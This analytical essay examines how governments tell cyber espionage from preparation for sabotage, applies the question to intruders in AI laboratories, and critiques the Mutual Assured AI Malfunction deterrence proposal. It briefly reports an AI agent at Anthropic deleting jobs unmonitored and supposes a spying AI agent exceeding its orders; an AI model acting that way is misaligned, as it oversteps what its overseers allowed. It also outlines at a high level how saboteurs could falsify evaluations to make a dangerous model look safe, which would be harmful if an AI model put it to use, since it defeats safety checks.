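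There is some evidence that governments fear sabotage when they discover an intrusion. In 1998 and 1999 Russian intruders copied files from unclassified American networks, in a case known as Moonlight Maze. They damaged nothing, but the deputy secretary of defence, John Hamre, told Congress that the country was "in the middle of a cyber war". After Russian hackers got into Pentagon systems in 2015, Defence Secretary Ash Carter said that having anyone inside was bad "whatever their motivation". His concern was reasonable, because a spy's access is often enough to do harm. The hackers who wiped computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco and at Sony Pictures needed no more access than a defensive spy would.

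Jon Lindsay, the third reviewer, thought the fear was exaggerated. Lindsay argued that hacking is so useful for collecting intelligence that an intruder has a lot to lose by attacking. An attack reveals the intruder's methods and may end the spying. A sensible government will therefore usually prefer to keep spying, and its target can infer that preference. Slayton added that some of the alarm comes from military agencies that want larger budgets and security companies that want customers.

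Buchanan replied that the dilemma depends on what policymakers believe, right or wrong. He gave the same answer when Slayton doubted that attackers in general have the advantage over defenders. That is a fair reply, but it makes his argument depend on who is in charge and what they have lived through. States have traditionally tolerated espionage as part of international relations, as Brown (2015), in *Cyber Espionage or Cyber Attack*, notes, although he thinks the internet may be changing this. Officials who deal with intrusions every week may stay calm about one that horrifies a minister. (Whether frightened ministers then use force is a separate question.)

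### The distinction problem

In 2010 the vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff circulated a list of standard military terms, *Joint Terminology for Cyberspace Operations* (Cartwright). It defined cyber operational preparation of the environment (OPE) as "non-intelligence enabling functions" carried out to "plan and prepare for potential follow-on military operations". These functions include identifying data, mapping how a network is set up, finding its weaknesses, and ensuring future access for when hostilities start.

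A spy does all of these things too. The definition separates OPE from intelligence work by its purpose, which the people defending the network don't know. The same list counts both gathering information from a target's computers and damaging them as offensive operations. A Chinese reader could reasonably conclude that American officers didn't sharply distinguish espionage from attack either.

Buchanan and Cunningham call this the distinction problem. The problem is harder because an intruder's purpose can change without leaving any trace. A spy with an administrator's password can usually delete files as well as copy them, and a government can give new orders to hackers who are already inside. A 2013 book from China's Academy of Military Science says that an operator can turn surveillance into attack by pressing a key. In 2016 Xi Jinping complained that "we do not know who came in", and warned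 that a hidden intrusion could stay dormant for years before someone activated it.

The intruder can't easily clear up the misunderstanding. A government that admits to being inside a network will probably lose its access. Its promise to only read data would offer little reassurance, because it could change its mind the next day. Jervis saw the same problem in ordinary diplomacy, where leaders can't bind their successors or even their future selves.

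An intruder can more easily reveal its access to threaten a rival than to reassure it. The Washington Post reported in June 2017 that the Obama administration had approved an operation to put code into sensitive Russian systems in response to Russian interference in the 2016 election. The operation was meant to be noticed, according to Defense One's *Writing the Rules of Cyberwar*. Such a threat is believable because the access itself proves that the intruder could do damage, while nothing comparable proves that it won't.

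Buchanan and Cunningham list several clues that can help defenders tell preparation for an attack from spying. An intruder who tests a small attack, or whose hidden code suddenly starts communicating more, may be getting ready to strike, though routine spying can also produce a burst of communication. An intruder who was easy to find may have planned to use the access at once and not bothered to hide. Breaking into the computers that control a power station also suggests sabotage, because they hold few secrets.

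The timing of an intrusion is especially hard to interpret. An intrusion that began just before or during a crisis might show that the intruder wants to influence the crisis. But Buchanan and Cunningham also say that a serious attack takes so long to prepare that starting during a crisis is almost certainly too late. On that reasoning, a recent intruder is more likely to be a spy sent to find out what the other side will do next, and an intruder who has been there for two years is more worrying.

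### Centrifuges, a blackout, teenagers and a broken router

The two best-known cases of sabotage by computer both began with a long period of quiet reconnaissance. Stuxnet, code that became public in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz by changing the speed at which they spun while showing their operators normal readings. The security company Kaspersky later found evidence that earlier code had spied extensively on Iranian targets. The information it gathered was of little use except for attacking Iran, because the finished weapon was tailored to the Iranian machines and wouldn't have worked on North Korean ones. But if Iran had found the earlier code in time, it could easily have taken it for ordinary espionage on a nuclear programme that many governments were trying to assess.

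On 23 December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies. They had broken in months earlier by sending infected emails to office staff. They then collected passwords, learned how the operators ran the grid, and found a way into the control system. American investigators concluded that the attackers' greatest strength was this reconnaissance, not their tools or expertise. Some evidence suggests that the operation started as espionage and only later became an attack. If so, a defender who found the intruders that summer could have correctly identified them as spies and still failed to foresee the attack.

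The opposite mistake happened in February 1998. The United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, which was obstructing UN weapons inspectors, when someone broke into the military's logistics and communications networks. John Campbell, a general on the Joint Staff, worried that disabling one part of the logistics system would make it hard to deploy forces at all. Senior officials feared that Saddam Hussein's hackers were preparing to cripple the operation. Several parts of the government had begun preparing a response when investigators traced the intrusion, code-named Solar Sunrise, to three teenagers and their 20-year-old mentor, who had done it for fun.

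It was reasonable for the officials to suspect Iraq, because the intruders were in the right networks at the right moment to do what Iraq would have wanted. But little in the intrusion itself pointed to Iraq, and without the planned air strikes the officials would probably have thought of Iraq much later, if at all.

Spying can also cause damage by accident. In 2012 Syria lost almost all its internet connections, and many observers assumed that the government had cut them to hamper the rebels. Two years later Snowden said that American hackers had caused the outage by breaking a central router while trying to install spying software on it. Buchanan told Defense One that it is hard to know whether the story is true. It is at least plausible, since altering a running machine can break it. A victim who had found American code on the broken router during a civil war would hardly have believed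 that the Americans had only meant to spy.

### Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon

In two recent cases, American officials did say whether the intrusion they had found was meant to gather intelligence or to prepare for sabotage. They linked the hackers in both cases to the Chinese government, and the hackers are known by names Microsoft gave them.

In May 2023, Microsoft disclosed that a hacking group called Volt Typhoon had broken into companies that run American infrastructure, including some on Guam, a Pacific island with important American bases. In February 2024, the National Security Agency, the FBI, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and their foreign partners published a warning about the group. The American agencies had high confidence that it was preparing to disrupt water, power, transport and communications in a crisis or war.

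The agencies gave several reasons for ruling out ordinary espionage. The group had broken into small utilities that held little a foreign intelligence service would want to read. It spent nine months moving through one water company's network until it reached a server next to the controls for treatment plants and wells. It took passwords and diagrams of control equipment, and repeatedly returned to some victims to check that the passwords still worked. The agencies found that it had kept its access to some networks for at least five years.

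Breaking into a small water company's network resembles Jervis's example of a transport link with no commercial value. A spy would have little reason to spend months there, but someone planning to distract the United States during a war over Taiwan might.

Salt Typhoon, which became public in the autumn of 2024, looked quite different, and the FBI called it espionage. The hackers broke into at least nine American telecoms companies and collected records of who called whom, particularly around Washington. They listened to some calls, targeted the phones of people in both presidential campaigns, and reached systems that the companies use to carry out court-ordered wiretaps. An intelligence service would want all of this, especially to learn which of its own agents the FBI was wiretapping.

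Salt Typhoon could probably also have used its access to telecoms equipment to disrupt phone service. Officials classified the intrusion by what the hackers had done so far and what they seemed to be looking for. That was sensible, but the classification could become outdated as quickly as it did in Ukraine.

The United States did not respond to Volt Typhoon or Salt Typhoon with force. It published Volt Typhoon's methods and told companies how to remove the intruders, and the FBI got a court's permission to delete the group's malware from hundreds of privately owned American routers. It imposed sanctions on a Chinese cybersecurity company over Salt Typhoon in January 2025. In December 2025, the Financial Times reported that Washington had dropped a plan to sanction China's Ministry of State Security as well, to avoid endangering a trade truce.

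China publicly denied both operations. But according to the Wall Street Journal, Chinese officials at a private meeting in Geneva in December 2024 linked the infrastructure intrusions to American support for Taiwan. The remarks were indirect, but the Americans present took them as an admission and a warning. If the Americans were right, China used its access the way the Obama administration had reportedly meant to use its code in Russia.

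The two cases show that defenders can sometimes tell intelligence gathering from preparation for sabotage when conditions are favourable. American officials could compare many victims, which no single water company could have done. They could presumably draw on secret intelligence about China's plans. They also had time. Microsoft had only moderate confidence in May 2023 that the group was preparing for disruption, and the agencies took almost nine more months to announce that they had high confidence. In a crisis, a president might have to decide in a day or two.

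### Intruders in an AI company

The clue that worked best against Volt Typhoon was its choice of targets. A water company holds very little information worth stealing, so an intruder is more likely to be interested in sabotage. Its office computers and pumps are also on different networks, or should be, so moving from one to the other suggests that an intruder is preparing to cause damage. An AI laboratory would find it harder to infer an intruder's purpose this way, because the machines a saboteur would want to damage also hold information that spies and thieves would want to read.

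If the company finds an intruder in its email, the most likely explanation is intelligence gathering, because staff messages are an obvious place to look for a rival's plans. But the attackers in Ukraine also began with office email. The company can learn more from whose messages the intruder read. A government that wanted to assess its rival would read those of the chief executive, the research leaders and the people who test models. Someone who read only the messages of the engineers who run the computing cluster might be looking for a way into it, which would fit sabotage and theft of the model equally well.

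A government assessing a rival most wants its test results, so a spy who reaches them needs to go no further. A saboteur has less reason to be there, but could alter the results to make a good model look poor, so that the company abandons it, or a dangerous one look safe, so that the company releases it. The company can therefore look for signs that the intruder tried to change anything. If an intruder who could already read the files went to some trouble to get permission to change them, that would be a reason to suspect sabotage. The company can also compare the files with backups that the intruder couldn't reach. A match would be some evidence that nothing had been changed, but the intruder might have meant to make changes later.

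An intruder is most worrying in the system that runs the training, and their purpose is hardest to determine there. They could follow the run's progress in the logs, copy the weights, or sabotage the run by corrupting the training data, damaging the saved copies from which it restarts after a crash, or stopping the job. Spying, theft and sabotage all require an understanding of the system, and an intruder may want high-level permissions for any of them. A large transfer of data out of the company would suggest theft. An intruder who studied the backups and the restart procedure but copied very little would be more alarming, because this information matters most to someone who wants to cause lasting damage.

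Even actual damage might not reveal whether an intruder intended sabotage, because training runs often fail anyway. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model, about one every three hours, and attributed most of them to faulty hardware. A careful saboteur could disguise damage as one of these failures. A spy could also cause a failure by accident, as Snowden says happened in Syria, and the company would then find foreign code on a machine that had just ruined a week's work. If the spy were an AI agent that had exceeded its orders, even the government that sent it might not be able to explain what had happened.

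The company's own records may also be poor. Anthropic had no monitoring record to check even when one of its own AI agents deleted jobs. A company that keeps full records of what each account read, changed and copied has a much better chance of telling a spy from a saboteur.

### The same evidence in quiet times and in a crisis

When the clues are weak, a government's decision depends largely on what it believed before it found the intruder. A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much those earlier beliefs matter.

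Suppose a company finds that an intruder has mapped its training system. Perhaps 60% of saboteurs would do that before anyone caught them, and 50% of spies would. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 1.2, which means that the clue is 1.2 times as likely if the intruder is a saboteur. The rule for updating a belief, known as Bayes' theorem, can be written in terms of odds:

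posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds describe what the government believed before it saw the clue, and the posterior odds describe what it should believe afterwards. Its prior that any intruder in this system is preparing sabotage might be 5% in a quiet period and 40% in a crisis over Taiwan.

Suppose also that a forceful response, such as disabling the rival's hacking operation, does the defender 20 units of harm, including the risk of retaliation, and that unprevented sabotage does 100. If the response always works, the defender should respond whenever the chance of sabotage is above 20%, because at 20% the expected harm from not responding is also 20 units.

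| | Quiet period | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of sabotage before the clue | 5% | 40% |
| The same chance as odds | 1 to 19 | 2 to 3 |
| Odds after multiplying by 1.2 | 1.2 to 19 | 2.4 to 3 |
| Chance of sabotage after the clue | about 6% | about 44% |
| Expected loss from waiting | about 6 | about 44 |
| Cost of responding | 20 | 20 |
| Cheaper choice | wait | respond |

The government makes opposite decisions on identical evidence. The clue matters little, adding only one percentage point in the quiet period and about four in the crisis. Something similar probably happened during Solar Sunrise, when the planned air strikes did more than anything in the intrusion to make officials suspect Iraq. American military doctrine explicitly allows for this. Under the definition of hostile intent that Cartwright quotes, the evidence needed to establish it varies with international tension, among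 other things.

A better clue could change the government's decision. To bring the 44% down to the 20% threshold, the government would need a further clue about 3.2 times as likely to come from a spy as from a saboteur. Evidence that the intruder had spent weeks searching for test results and had never touched the backups might be enough. Investigators would have to find that evidence before the government acted, which might take longer than it was willing to wait.

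The result also depends on how much damage the response prevents. If it prevents only half, the threshold rises to 40%, and the case for responding in the crisis becomes very weak. Removing the intruder might cost 2 instead of 20, and if it worked every time, the company should do it in both situations. But nobody can be sure they have found every way the intruder could get back in, so a frightened government may want to do more.

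The 40% is the most doubtful part of the calculation. Governments also spy more during a crisis, because they want to know what the other side will do, so tension alone doesn't make a particular intruder much more likely to be a saboteur. The 5% in the quiet period means 19 spies for every saboteur. If a crisis doubled the number of spies and quadrupled the number of saboteurs, there would be 38 spies for every 4 saboteurs. The chance of sabotage would then be under 10% before the clue and about 11% after it, still well below the threshold. With twice as many spies, the number of saboteurs would have to rise about 25-fold to justify starting at 40%.

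A government that jumped to 40% merely because relations were bad would therefore probably be mistaken. It would have a better reason if its rival had threatened to sabotage AI projects. A proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would have states make such threats.

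## When sabotage of AI projects is itself a proposed or reported policy

After a government makes such threats, its rival should consider each later intrusion more likely to be preparation for sabotage. The calculation above assumed 19 spies for every saboteur in a quiet period. Suppose a rival declares that it will sabotage any AI project it considers dangerous, so that defenders should now expect four saboteurs for every 19 spies. After the same weak clue, the chance that an intruder is preparing sabotage would be just over 20%. Under these assumptions, a forceful response would be justified even without a crisis over Taiwan.

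The threat of sabotage also makes real spies more dangerous. A spy who reports that a model is becoming too powerful may be ordered to wreck the training run, and will already be in place to do it. Even with one saboteur for every 19 spies, the expected loss would reach the same threshold if each spy had a 15% chance of getting such an order.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

MAIM, the best-known proposal for such threats, comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Eric Schmidt used to run Google. Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time and now leads AI at Meta.

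The argument for sabotage starts from the prospect of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that had it alone might develop new weapons so quickly that even nuclear-armed rivals couldn't resist. If the state lost control of its AI, its rivals would be in danger too. So rivals have reason to stop the project whether or not it goes as its owner intends.

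Rival states also have the means to sabotage AI projects, because training the strongest models takes huge data centres that are hard to hide or protect. A state that tries to pull ahead should therefore expect its rivals to disable its project before it is finished, and this may deter it from trying.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the major powers are already in this situation and that no treaty was needed to create it. But they want states to manage it deliberately, as the nuclear powers eventually managed their own standoff. They describe a series of escalating steps a state could take against a rival's project.

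| Step | What the state does |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Quietly finds out about the rival's AI projects |
| Covert sabotage | Uses insiders or hackers to tamper with training data, model weights or chip factories, so that the finished model disappoints |
| Overt cyberattack | Visibly disrupts a data centre's cooling or a nearby power plant |
| Physical attack | Strikes the data centre itself |
| Wider hostilities | Threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI |

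They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary, and they want states to get better at cyberattacks partly so as to avoid them.

Espionage stops short of sabotage, but the later steps of escalation depend on it. A state needs spies to learn what to attack and, more importantly, whether to attack at all. Without them, it might attack a data centre that was only serving customers. Hendrycks and colleagues hope the threat of sabotage will eventually push rivals to allow inspections, so that nobody has to make this decision on stolen information alone. Until then, they expect spying to be easy, and suggest that one unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most companies' projects.

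They also want each side to know that the other is ready to sabotage, and to know the order in which attacks would escalate, so that neither mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. They would discourage states from fortifying their data centres, because a state that made its project safe from attack would seem to be preparing to pull far ahead of its rivals.

### Why spying might prevent a strike

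Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state attacks if it believes its rival is about to break away. Without good information it has to guess, and it may be too frightened to wait for certainty. Suppose that striking the rival's project would bring a loss of 1 unit through retaliation and reduced trade, while letting the rival break away would bring a loss of 50. If a strike always works, striking has the smaller expected loss whenever the chance of a breakaway is above 2%. The state would therefore hold back only if it were at least 98% sure that no breakaway was coming, and few governments could be that sure from satellite photographs.

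Suppose the government puts the chance of a breakaway at 10%, and a source inside the laboratory reports that none is under way. The source would give this report 95% of the time if it were true and 5% of the time if it were false. The chance of a breakaway falls to about 0.6%, and the government can wait. If the rival has an equally good source, it can wait too. U-2 flights gave Eisenhower this kind of reassurance about Soviet bombers.

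Spying may also discourage a state from trying to pull far ahead of its rivals, because the state can't count on keeping the attempt secret. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, September 2025) argues that a standoff is more stable when each side's projects are visible and vulnerable to the other, and that a race between secret, heavily protected projects would lead to panic.

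How much a spy can reassure a government depends on how often the spy is wrong. If the rival hides its project so well that the source would miss a breakaway half the time, a report that finds nothing lowers the chance of one only from 10% to about 5.5%. On these numbers the government should still strike. The rival would have good reason to mislead the source, since looking harmless could help it avoid sabotage.

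The invented figure of 50 for the harm of a breakaway matters even more. If a breakaway were only five times as bad as a strike, the threshold for striking would be 20%, and the government could wait even without a source. Spying therefore does most to prevent war between governments that greatly fear each other's AI, but those governments also need the most reliable spies.

### Why spying might provoke one

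The counterargument is that a target will treat spying as the first stage of an attack, because it is the first step on MAIM's escalation ladder. An official who found foreign intruders in a training system could cite the ladder to argue against waiting for the second step.

MAIM also weakens Lindsay's argument that spies have too much to lose by attacking. Under MAIM, a government that thinks its rival is about to pull far ahead will attack even though it loses its access, because it will never have a greater need to use that access. The laboratory is therefore most at risk when its research is going best. Even if an intruder has only read its files for years, the laboratory can infer little from that about what the intruder will do then.

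Catching spies could alarm the rival that sent them. If a laboratory improves its security and removes every foreign intruder shortly before a large training run, its rival suddenly knows much less and may reasonably wonder about the timing. The laboratory may only have wanted to protect its trade secrets, but a state about to pull far ahead in AI would have done the same.

Hendrycks and Khoja unintentionally give the target of espionage more reason to suspect sabotage. They answer critics who doubt that governments would be ready to act by saying that spy agencies need little excuse to watch a rival's AI projects, and military hackers little excuse to prepare attacks on data centres, because this is their job even when the stakes are low. If they are right, a laboratory that finds a government's spies in its systems can assume that somebody else in that government is working on ways to damage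 it.

A reader defending MAIM suggested that stealing a rival's weights is arguably a way of "maiming" its project, because the theft reduces the rival's lead. The comment appeared below *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney's April 2025 criticism of MAIM. The thief might see the theft as a mild alternative to sabotage, but the victim would see it as losing its most valuable property to a government that had also threatened to attack it.

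Both arguments can be right, because they mostly concern different times. Spying reassures the government doing it as long as its spies are accurate and undetected, but it alarms the target if they are caught. The spies' aim also matters. A government that follows MAIM has to study how to damage a training run, since it must be able to carry out its threat, while one that only wants to know whether a breakaway is coming does not.

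### What a spy would have to see

The reassurance depends on a government being able to recognise a breakaway, and Arnold (2025) argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that governments often couldn't.

Arnold's main complaint is that governments watch the wrong things. Computing power, chips and data centres are the easiest parts of an AI programme to observe, but they show a country's resources rather than its progress. A new algorithm, a new model design or a way to learn from less data could matter as much, and none of these is visible in a photograph of a building. Arnold's example is DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025. It needed much less hardware than comparable American models, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

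As a result, a government may strike too early. Arnold imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. Washington sabotages the project, China retaliates, and the two countries are in a conflict because of a misreading. A government may also strike too late, or never, because its spies missed a new model design and the chip count looked normal.

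A government that is prepared to sabotage rival AI projects risks acting too late if it waits for proof, and mistakenly attacking a cloud service if it acts on hints. Without better information, it can reduce one risk only by accepting more of the other. Arnold expects frightened governments to act on hints, because being overtaken seems permanent and a mistaken strike may seem survivable.

Speed makes this worse because MAIM depends on a period when a breakaway is visible but not yet complete, and Arnold thinks this period might be very short. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2014 about an AI that might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in minutes, hours or days. No spy agency could collect the evidence, check it and get a decision from a president in that time.

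The work is also spread across at least a dozen American laboratories building frontier models, by Arnold's count, some with several sites. American spies probably have the harder job, because Chinese companies work closely with their government and the Chinese state can watch its own people more freely. The models that Chinese laboratories release partly offset this disadvantage.

Arnold also describes a spiral in which each side attacks first because it expects the other to. This part of the argument is weaker. In a nuclear crisis, a country might attack first to destroy the missiles aimed at it. But a rival that lost its data centres would still have its missiles and hackers, and could use them to disable the attacker's own AI project. Striking first under MAIM mostly ensures that both sides lose their projects, though a government might do it anyway if it believed it was about to fall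 behind for good.

### Wildeford and Delaney's objections and the reply

Wildeford and Delaney compared MAIM with mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff it takes its name from. They listed seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence work. For example, everyone knows what a nuclear attack is, can see it coming and can usually tell who launched it. They concluded that MAIM fails four of the seven and that the other three are doubtful.

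Hendrycks and Khoja answered this and several other critiques in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits and which had published Arnold's essay a month earlier. They have a good reply to part of the comparison. Nuclear deterrence works by threatening to punish an attack afterwards, so the victim has to know who attacked and must have weapons left. MAIM works by stopping the project, which a saboteur can do without being identified or having to survive a first strike.

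The attacker's identity still matters, though. Covert sabotage can slow a project down, but Hendrycks and Khoja also want states to use a series of small attacks to show a rival that they are getting more worried. The rival will miss that warning if it blames a ruined training run on faulty chips, and will misread it if it blames the wrong country.

The critics also say that nobody knows what would trigger sabotage. AI improves gradually, and Wildeford and Delaney ask at which point China should draw a line. Hendrycks and Khoja point to "intelligence recursion", which they define as AI research carried out entirely by AI systems. They add that a threat can work without a precise trigger. American generals have suggested that they might answer a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. The generals have never said how severe the attack would have to be, but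 rivals seem unwilling to test the threshold.

A vague threat can deter, but it is hard to detect recursion, the point at which AI systems carry out AI research themselves. Laboratories already use AI for part of their research and could hand over the rest gradually. From outside, a data centre full of AI systems doing research would look like any other busy data centre. Only somebody with access to the company's systems or staff could tell how much of the research people still do, so using recursion as a trigger would make governments depend even more on spies.

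It is also unclear how much time they would have to notice. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks that recursion might produce superintelligence in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months to years, which would leave time to intervene. If those projections are right, a spy in the company's network could report in time, though a human source might still be too slow.

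Hendrycks and Khoja's weakest answer is to the objection that a rival could deter the sabotage itself. Wildeford and Delaney note that the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, so Washington might not believe their threat of sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja's own example strengthens the objection. If a vague nuclear threat has protected the American power grid, it might also protect a power plant that supplies an American data centre, and a nearby power plant is one of the targets on the MAIM ladder.

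Hendrycks and Khoja argue that as officials come to understand superintelligence, they will see racing to build it as an act of war and sabotage as self-defence. Countries that are behind in the race may come to agree. The leading country has strong reasons not to, and its government would decide how to retaliate against sabotage.

Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that governments will recognise the danger and be willing to risk a war over it. Most people now see training a model as normal business and firing missiles at a data centre as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja's answer about spy agencies and military hackers shows that governments will collect information and prepare attacks, but not that a president would order an attack.

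They largely concede the point about visibility. They agree that bad intelligence and sudden breakthroughs raise "the odds of conflict", but say that this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks rejecting MAIM would remove the problem, but it doesn't answer Wildeford and Delaney's narrower question of whether MAIM would work. The invented numbers at the start of this section also suggest that an open threat of sabotage adds a danger of its own, by making every intrusion look worse.

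Hendrycks and Khoja would presumably answer that the threat exists anyway, and that governments can only agree on rules for it once they admit it. Whether they are right depends on whether governments would sabotage each other's AI projects without a doctrine that calls for it. If they would, MAIM describes an existing danger and might make it more manageable, but if they mostly wouldn't, teaching them to expect sabotage could create the danger. Wildeford and Delaney complained that the original paper never made clear whether it was predicting this standoff or recommending it. The defender who commented on their article agreed that the paper could have been clearer and said it did both.

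Another objection, from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND research institute, is that a state loses about as much by giving up its AI project as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this objection and reply that the threat would still slow the state down, because it would have to spend money on protection instead of research.

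That reply works for a while, but it may fail once the protection is finished. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) agrees that mutual deterrence slows both sides, but says that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left. It calls this situation dangerously unstable. MAIM therefore conflicts with ordinary security advice. Anthropic and OpenAI are under pressure to protect themselves against Chinese hackers, while Hendrycks and Khoja count the laboratories' "remarkably lax" security among the reasons that sabotage is feasible. A company that reached RAND's level 5 would stop most spies and thieves, but a frightened rival would then know less about a dangerous project and have only the more violent ways of stopping it.

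The argument was still unsettled in October 2026, when *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cited MAIM alongside Abecassis, Wildeford and Delaney, and a RAND working paper on the risks of preventive attack. Neither Washington nor Beijing is publicly known to have adopted MAIM as policy. But Politico reported in October 2026 that the United States had an office for sabotaging foreign technology.

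### The reported Technology Support Office

According to Ma's account of Politico's 22 October 2026 story, the Pentagon set up a Technology Support Office in April to covertly sabotage foreign technology programmes that could threaten American military superiority. It formed the office by reorganising two classified intelligence programmes that had been sabotaging technology on a smaller scale since 2023. If this is right, the work began under Joe Biden and the Trump administration expanded it.

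China's Global Times reported more details the same day in *Report: Pentagon forms an "elite" sabotage agency* (Zheng, 2026, in Chinese). According to the article, Politico had spoken to 12 current and former American national security officials. They said that Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, had pushed for the office, and that his adviser Tom Rakusan, a former senior CIA official, had been closely involved in creating it. Its staff reportedly includes engineers, special operations troops and intelligence officers.

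The office reportedly builds custom hacking tools and plans deceptions, such as tricking an adversary into installing potentially faulty parts in an important weapon. A former intelligence official who had worked closely with the office said it aimed to gain time or to stop adversaries from developing a technology. The office has no legal authority to carry out covert operations itself, so it works with senior military and intelligence officers.

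The Pentagon used the same statement to deny the story and the reported plan for officers to pose as business executives, so the denial doesn't dispute any particular detail of either. Governments also usually deny secret programmes that do exist, so the denial is weak evidence that this programme doesn't exist.

Twelve sources are a lot for an account of a secret programme, but all are anonymous, and neither Ma nor Zheng independently confirms it. Officials sometimes exaggerate a programme to get it more money or to frighten an adversary. The account is unproven but plausible, since the United States has sabotaged foreign technology before, most famously in Iran.

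Zheng also does not mention AI laboratories among the office's targets. The reported examples concern weapons, although a government that considers AI a source of military power could easily include a company like DeepSeek. The second step of the MAIM ladder would also involve damaging a rival's technology to buy time.

Hendrycks and colleagues say that for a standoff to be stable, rivals need to know what would provoke sabotage and how it would escalate. The reported office provides little of this information, because the United States has not announced what would trigger its use and denies that it exists. A Chinese official who believes Politico's report would learn that the United States sabotages technology, but not what China could do to avoid being sabotaged.

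Given the reported use of faulty parts, a laboratory that searched its computers and found no intruder could still suspect the machines it had bought. Chinese regulators already worry about this, and in July 2025 they summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any hidden means of control. If a Chinese training run on American chips now kept failing, its engineers would also have reason to consider whether the chips had been sabotaged.

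### When the same government spies and sabotages

A government usually divides espionage and sabotage between agencies. One may have orders to collect information and another to prepare attacks, with different lawyers and budgets. Even if the government keeps the two strictly separate, a laboratory that finds foreign code in its training system can't tell which purpose the code serves.

In the reported American case, the espionage and sabotage efforts even share personnel. Guancha's *Spies posing as businessmen to go undercover in China?* (2026) (in Chinese) names Rakusan, who spent 39 years at the CIA, as the official overseeing the planned deep-cover spying programme. Zheng reported both stories in the same article, so readers in China learned about the spying and the sabotage together.

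Information collected to judge a rival's progress can also be used for sabotage. Suppose a source tells the CIA when a Chinese company will finish its next training run. The date could help a president decide that there's no need to worry yet, but it could also help a saboteur choose the night when damage would set the company back most. The source can't control how it is used. An engineer who might have passed on test results to help two governments avoid a war would have good reason to hesitate if the same information could help wreck a colleague's work, and could expect harsher treatment if caught.

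Conducting both espionage and sabotage might restrain a government, because sabotage uses up access that spies want to keep. An agency that depends on a good source will often argue against an attack, and an official who hears both sides might choose to keep spying instead. But this debate would take place in secret, and the rival could not rely on the spies to win it.

Much of this would be true even if Politico's sources were wrong. Chinese officials already knew that the United States both spies and sabotages, from Stuxnet, the American plan to disable Iran's infrastructure, and the National Security Agency's years-long infiltration of Huawei. The story probably changed their view less than it would have changed the view of someone unfamiliar with these cases. Its new claim was that sabotage had become a growing, permanent activity aimed at technology in general.

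American officials have similar reasons to suspect China. They link the Chinese government to both Salt Typhoon, which spied on telecom companies, and Volt Typhoon, which they say broke into critical infrastructure to prepare for disrupting it in a crisis. There is no public evidence that China has sabotaged an AI project, but if OpenAI found Chinese intruders in its training cluster, it would have trouble ruling out sabotage.

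Guancha reports that David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, argued in Foreign Affairs for ending the long-standing ban on giving stolen commercial secrets to American companies. He wants oversight to prevent favouritism in choosing which companies benefit. If the ban ended, a Chinese company that found an American intruder would have to consider whether the stolen files were meant for intelligence analysts, saboteurs or an American competitor.

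China's official response has so far concerned the spying. In September 2026, after the CIA's deputy director spoke openly about targeting Chinese companies, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) accused Washington of violating its own rules, quoting a 2014 presidential directive and a 2022 executive order that forbid spying to give American companies a commercial advantage. The ministry demanded that the United States stop and promised to punish offenders under China's Counter-Espionage Law.

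The ministry described American spying as theft and unfair competition and did not call it preparation for an attack. This is mildly reassuring because it suggests that Beijing can treat even openly declared espionage as a police matter. But the ministry deals with trade, and it made the statement about six weeks before the sabotage story appeared. Zheng's article quotes no Chinese official on the reported office. The statement is therefore weak evidence of how China's security services would respond if they found American code in a laboratory's training system.

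## Whether discovered intrusions lead to escalation

Outsiders don't know how the Chinese government would respond to finding American code in a laboratory's training system, and the government itself may not have decided. Governments have found foreign intruders in important networks hundreds of times, but no state is publicly known to have used armed force against another mainly because of a network intrusion. Researchers disagree about whether this pattern would hold during a crisis between the United States and China, or after the discovery of an intruder in a project that both governments thought would decide their future.

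### Four possible reactions

In *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, Buchanan and Cunningham describe four ways a government could react if it discovered an intruder in an important network during a crisis, when both sides already think war is possible. They use "force" to mean either a physical attack or a cyberattack.

| Path | What the government concludes | Does it use force? |
|---|---|---|
| Inadvertent escalation | The intrusion is dangerous enough to require a forceful response | Yes |
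| Deliberate escalation | The intrusion is tolerable, but there are other reasons to fight | Yes |
| Dismissal as bluster | The intruder could not do much harm | No |
| Restraint for other reasons | The intrusion is dangerous, but fighting would be worse | No |

The worry that spying on AI companies could start a conflict nobody wanted applies only to inadvertent escalation. A government that escalates deliberately has other reasons to fight, so less spying probably wouldn't have prevented the conflict.

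The two peaceful paths differ in how long the peace is likely to last. A government that thinks hackers can't do much harm will probably stay calm the next time too, but one that held back because it would have lost a war may act differently once it has a stronger military.

Buchanan and Cunningham give four reasons why a government might escalate inadvertently, one of which is that it may fear a military disadvantage. If an intruder could shut down a command network, a general has a reason to attack while the network still works. Removing the intruder first would be better, but in a crisis there may not be time.

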